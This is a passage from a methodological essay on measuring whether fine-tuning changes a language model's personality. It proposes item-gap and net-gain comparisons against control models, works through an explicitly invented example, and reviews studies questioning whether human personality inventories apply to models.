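Two simple quantities would make such results easier to compare. Neither the quantities nor their names come from the papers discussed here. Let *G*<sub>m</sub> be the gain on measure *m*, meaning the score after training minus the score before it, with reverse-keyed items already reversed. Let *C*<sub>m</sub> be the control model's gain on the same measure. Then

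item gap = *G*<sub>trained</sub> − *G*<sub>unseen</sub>

net gain on *m* = *G*<sub>m</sub> − *C*<sub>m</sub>

The item gap estimates how much of the gain is limited to the trained items. It can be close to zero even when all the questionnaire scores are inflated, because a model that recognizes the trait will do equally well on both halves. The net gain excludes whatever the control also learned. Researchers should calculate it for every measure, including the criterion.

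### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains a model on six of the BFI-2's 12 extraversion items, with an outgoing person's answers. A control model learns to rate furniture. There are five runs of each kind, paired by random seed, and the averages are:

| Measure | Before | Trait training | Control training | Gain | Control's gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, 6 trained items | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
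| Extraversion, 6 unseen items | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Extraversion, unseen inventory | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Agreeableness, unseen inventory | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Replies that suggest company | 40% | 43% | 41% | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points |

A paper that reported only the full 12-item scale would show a rise from 3.2 to 4.4. Scores rose by 1.6 on the trained items and by 0.8 on the unseen ones. The item gap is therefore 0.8, which means half of the gain on the trained items did not carry over to the unseen ones.

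The other half still needs an explanation. On the unseen items, the average rating rose from 3.4 to 4.3 for forward-keyed items and fell from 3.0 to 2.3 for reverse-keyed ones. The estimated response bias therefore rose only from 0.2 to 0.3, so a habit of agreeing can't explain much. The net gain on these items ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 across the five pairs of runs, and the 95% confidence interval was also 0.5 to 0.9, so the model has clearly learned something that applies to new items.

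The rise in agreeableness suggests that much of this learning was not specific to extraversion. On the unseen inventory, the net gain in agreeableness was 0.3, nearly as large as the 0.4 for extraversion. Agreeableness would even seem to have risen more than extraversion if the control's gains were not subtracted. The control's scores ended up 50% farther from the midpoint, so the control's gains probably came from a tendency toward more extreme answers.

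The five net gains on the criterion measure were −3, 0, 2, 4 and 7 percentage points, with an average of 2 (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 6.7). A prompt to be outgoing raised the untrained model's rate from 40% to 78%, so the measure can change by much more. Even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of that 38-point rise.

Training taught the model to describe itself as more outgoing and probably more likable, including on items it hadn't seen. The results don't support the claim that its advice became more extraverted, but they don't rule out a small effect. That claim would be much stronger if the rate of suggesting company had risen to 60% in the trained model and stayed near 40% in the control, with agreeableness barely changed.

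### Is this too expensive?

Ten training runs are practical for small models. Rajput and colleagues report that each of their runs took about 14 to 32 hours on one data-center GPU, so ten would take about six to 13 days. *Beyond Persona Prompting* trained each of its two models five times on a single consumer GPU.

Researchers could often repeat each training run if they tested fewer variations. Rajput and colleagues report results for 44 combinations of model, method and training data, each trained once. With the same number of runs, they could have done four experiments, each with five trait-trained models and five controls.

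Rajput and colleagues did not have people evaluate their models' text, partly because of the cost of recruiting experts. New items and blind ratings of replies would cost money too. But splitting the items in advance or reporting the two keying directions separately costs almost nothing, as does including the untargeted traits, which most inventories already measure. A project with little money can start with these three steps and make a narrower claim.

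### Do human inventories fit language models at all?

A more fundamental objection is that better tests of an inventory score are pointless if the inventory doesn't measure personality in a language model. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for this concern in *Personality Without Persons?*. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories were appropriate for describing language models, and found that the original items were not but adapted items could be. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

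Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), a more conceptual critique, finds that models' test responses do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. The problem may extend beyond the Big Five. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of sexism, racism and morality that human tests need adapting before use on models.

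The design is still useful despite these findings, because it compares a model with its own earlier version and with a control, and so doesn't depend on large differences between existing models. A scale that barely distinguishes 244 models could still detect what fine-tuning did to one of them. *Beyond Persona Prompting* also recovered a fair approximation of the human five-factor structure by varying the profile within a trained model, which shows that results across models don't establish what happens within one.

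But the objection does limit what we can conclude from a gain on an inventory. If four traits normally rise and fall together, a higher extraversion score could easily reflect a general shift toward favorable answers. Measuring untargeted traits is therefore essential, and any claim about behavior has to rest mainly on the criterion measure.

Another response is to build questionnaires from the way models answer. Plisiecki and colleagues derived their two dimensions from models' responses to human questionnaires and tested a 48-item version on 206 models, including 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warmth and meaning score rose by an average of 0.20 and increased in 62 of the 67 pairs. The distress and flaws score rose by an average of only 0.04, with large changes in both directions. A questionnaire that fits models better can evidently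 detect what training does to their self-descriptions. But it can't show whether their other behavior has changed, and its 48 items could end up in a training file as easily as the BFI's.
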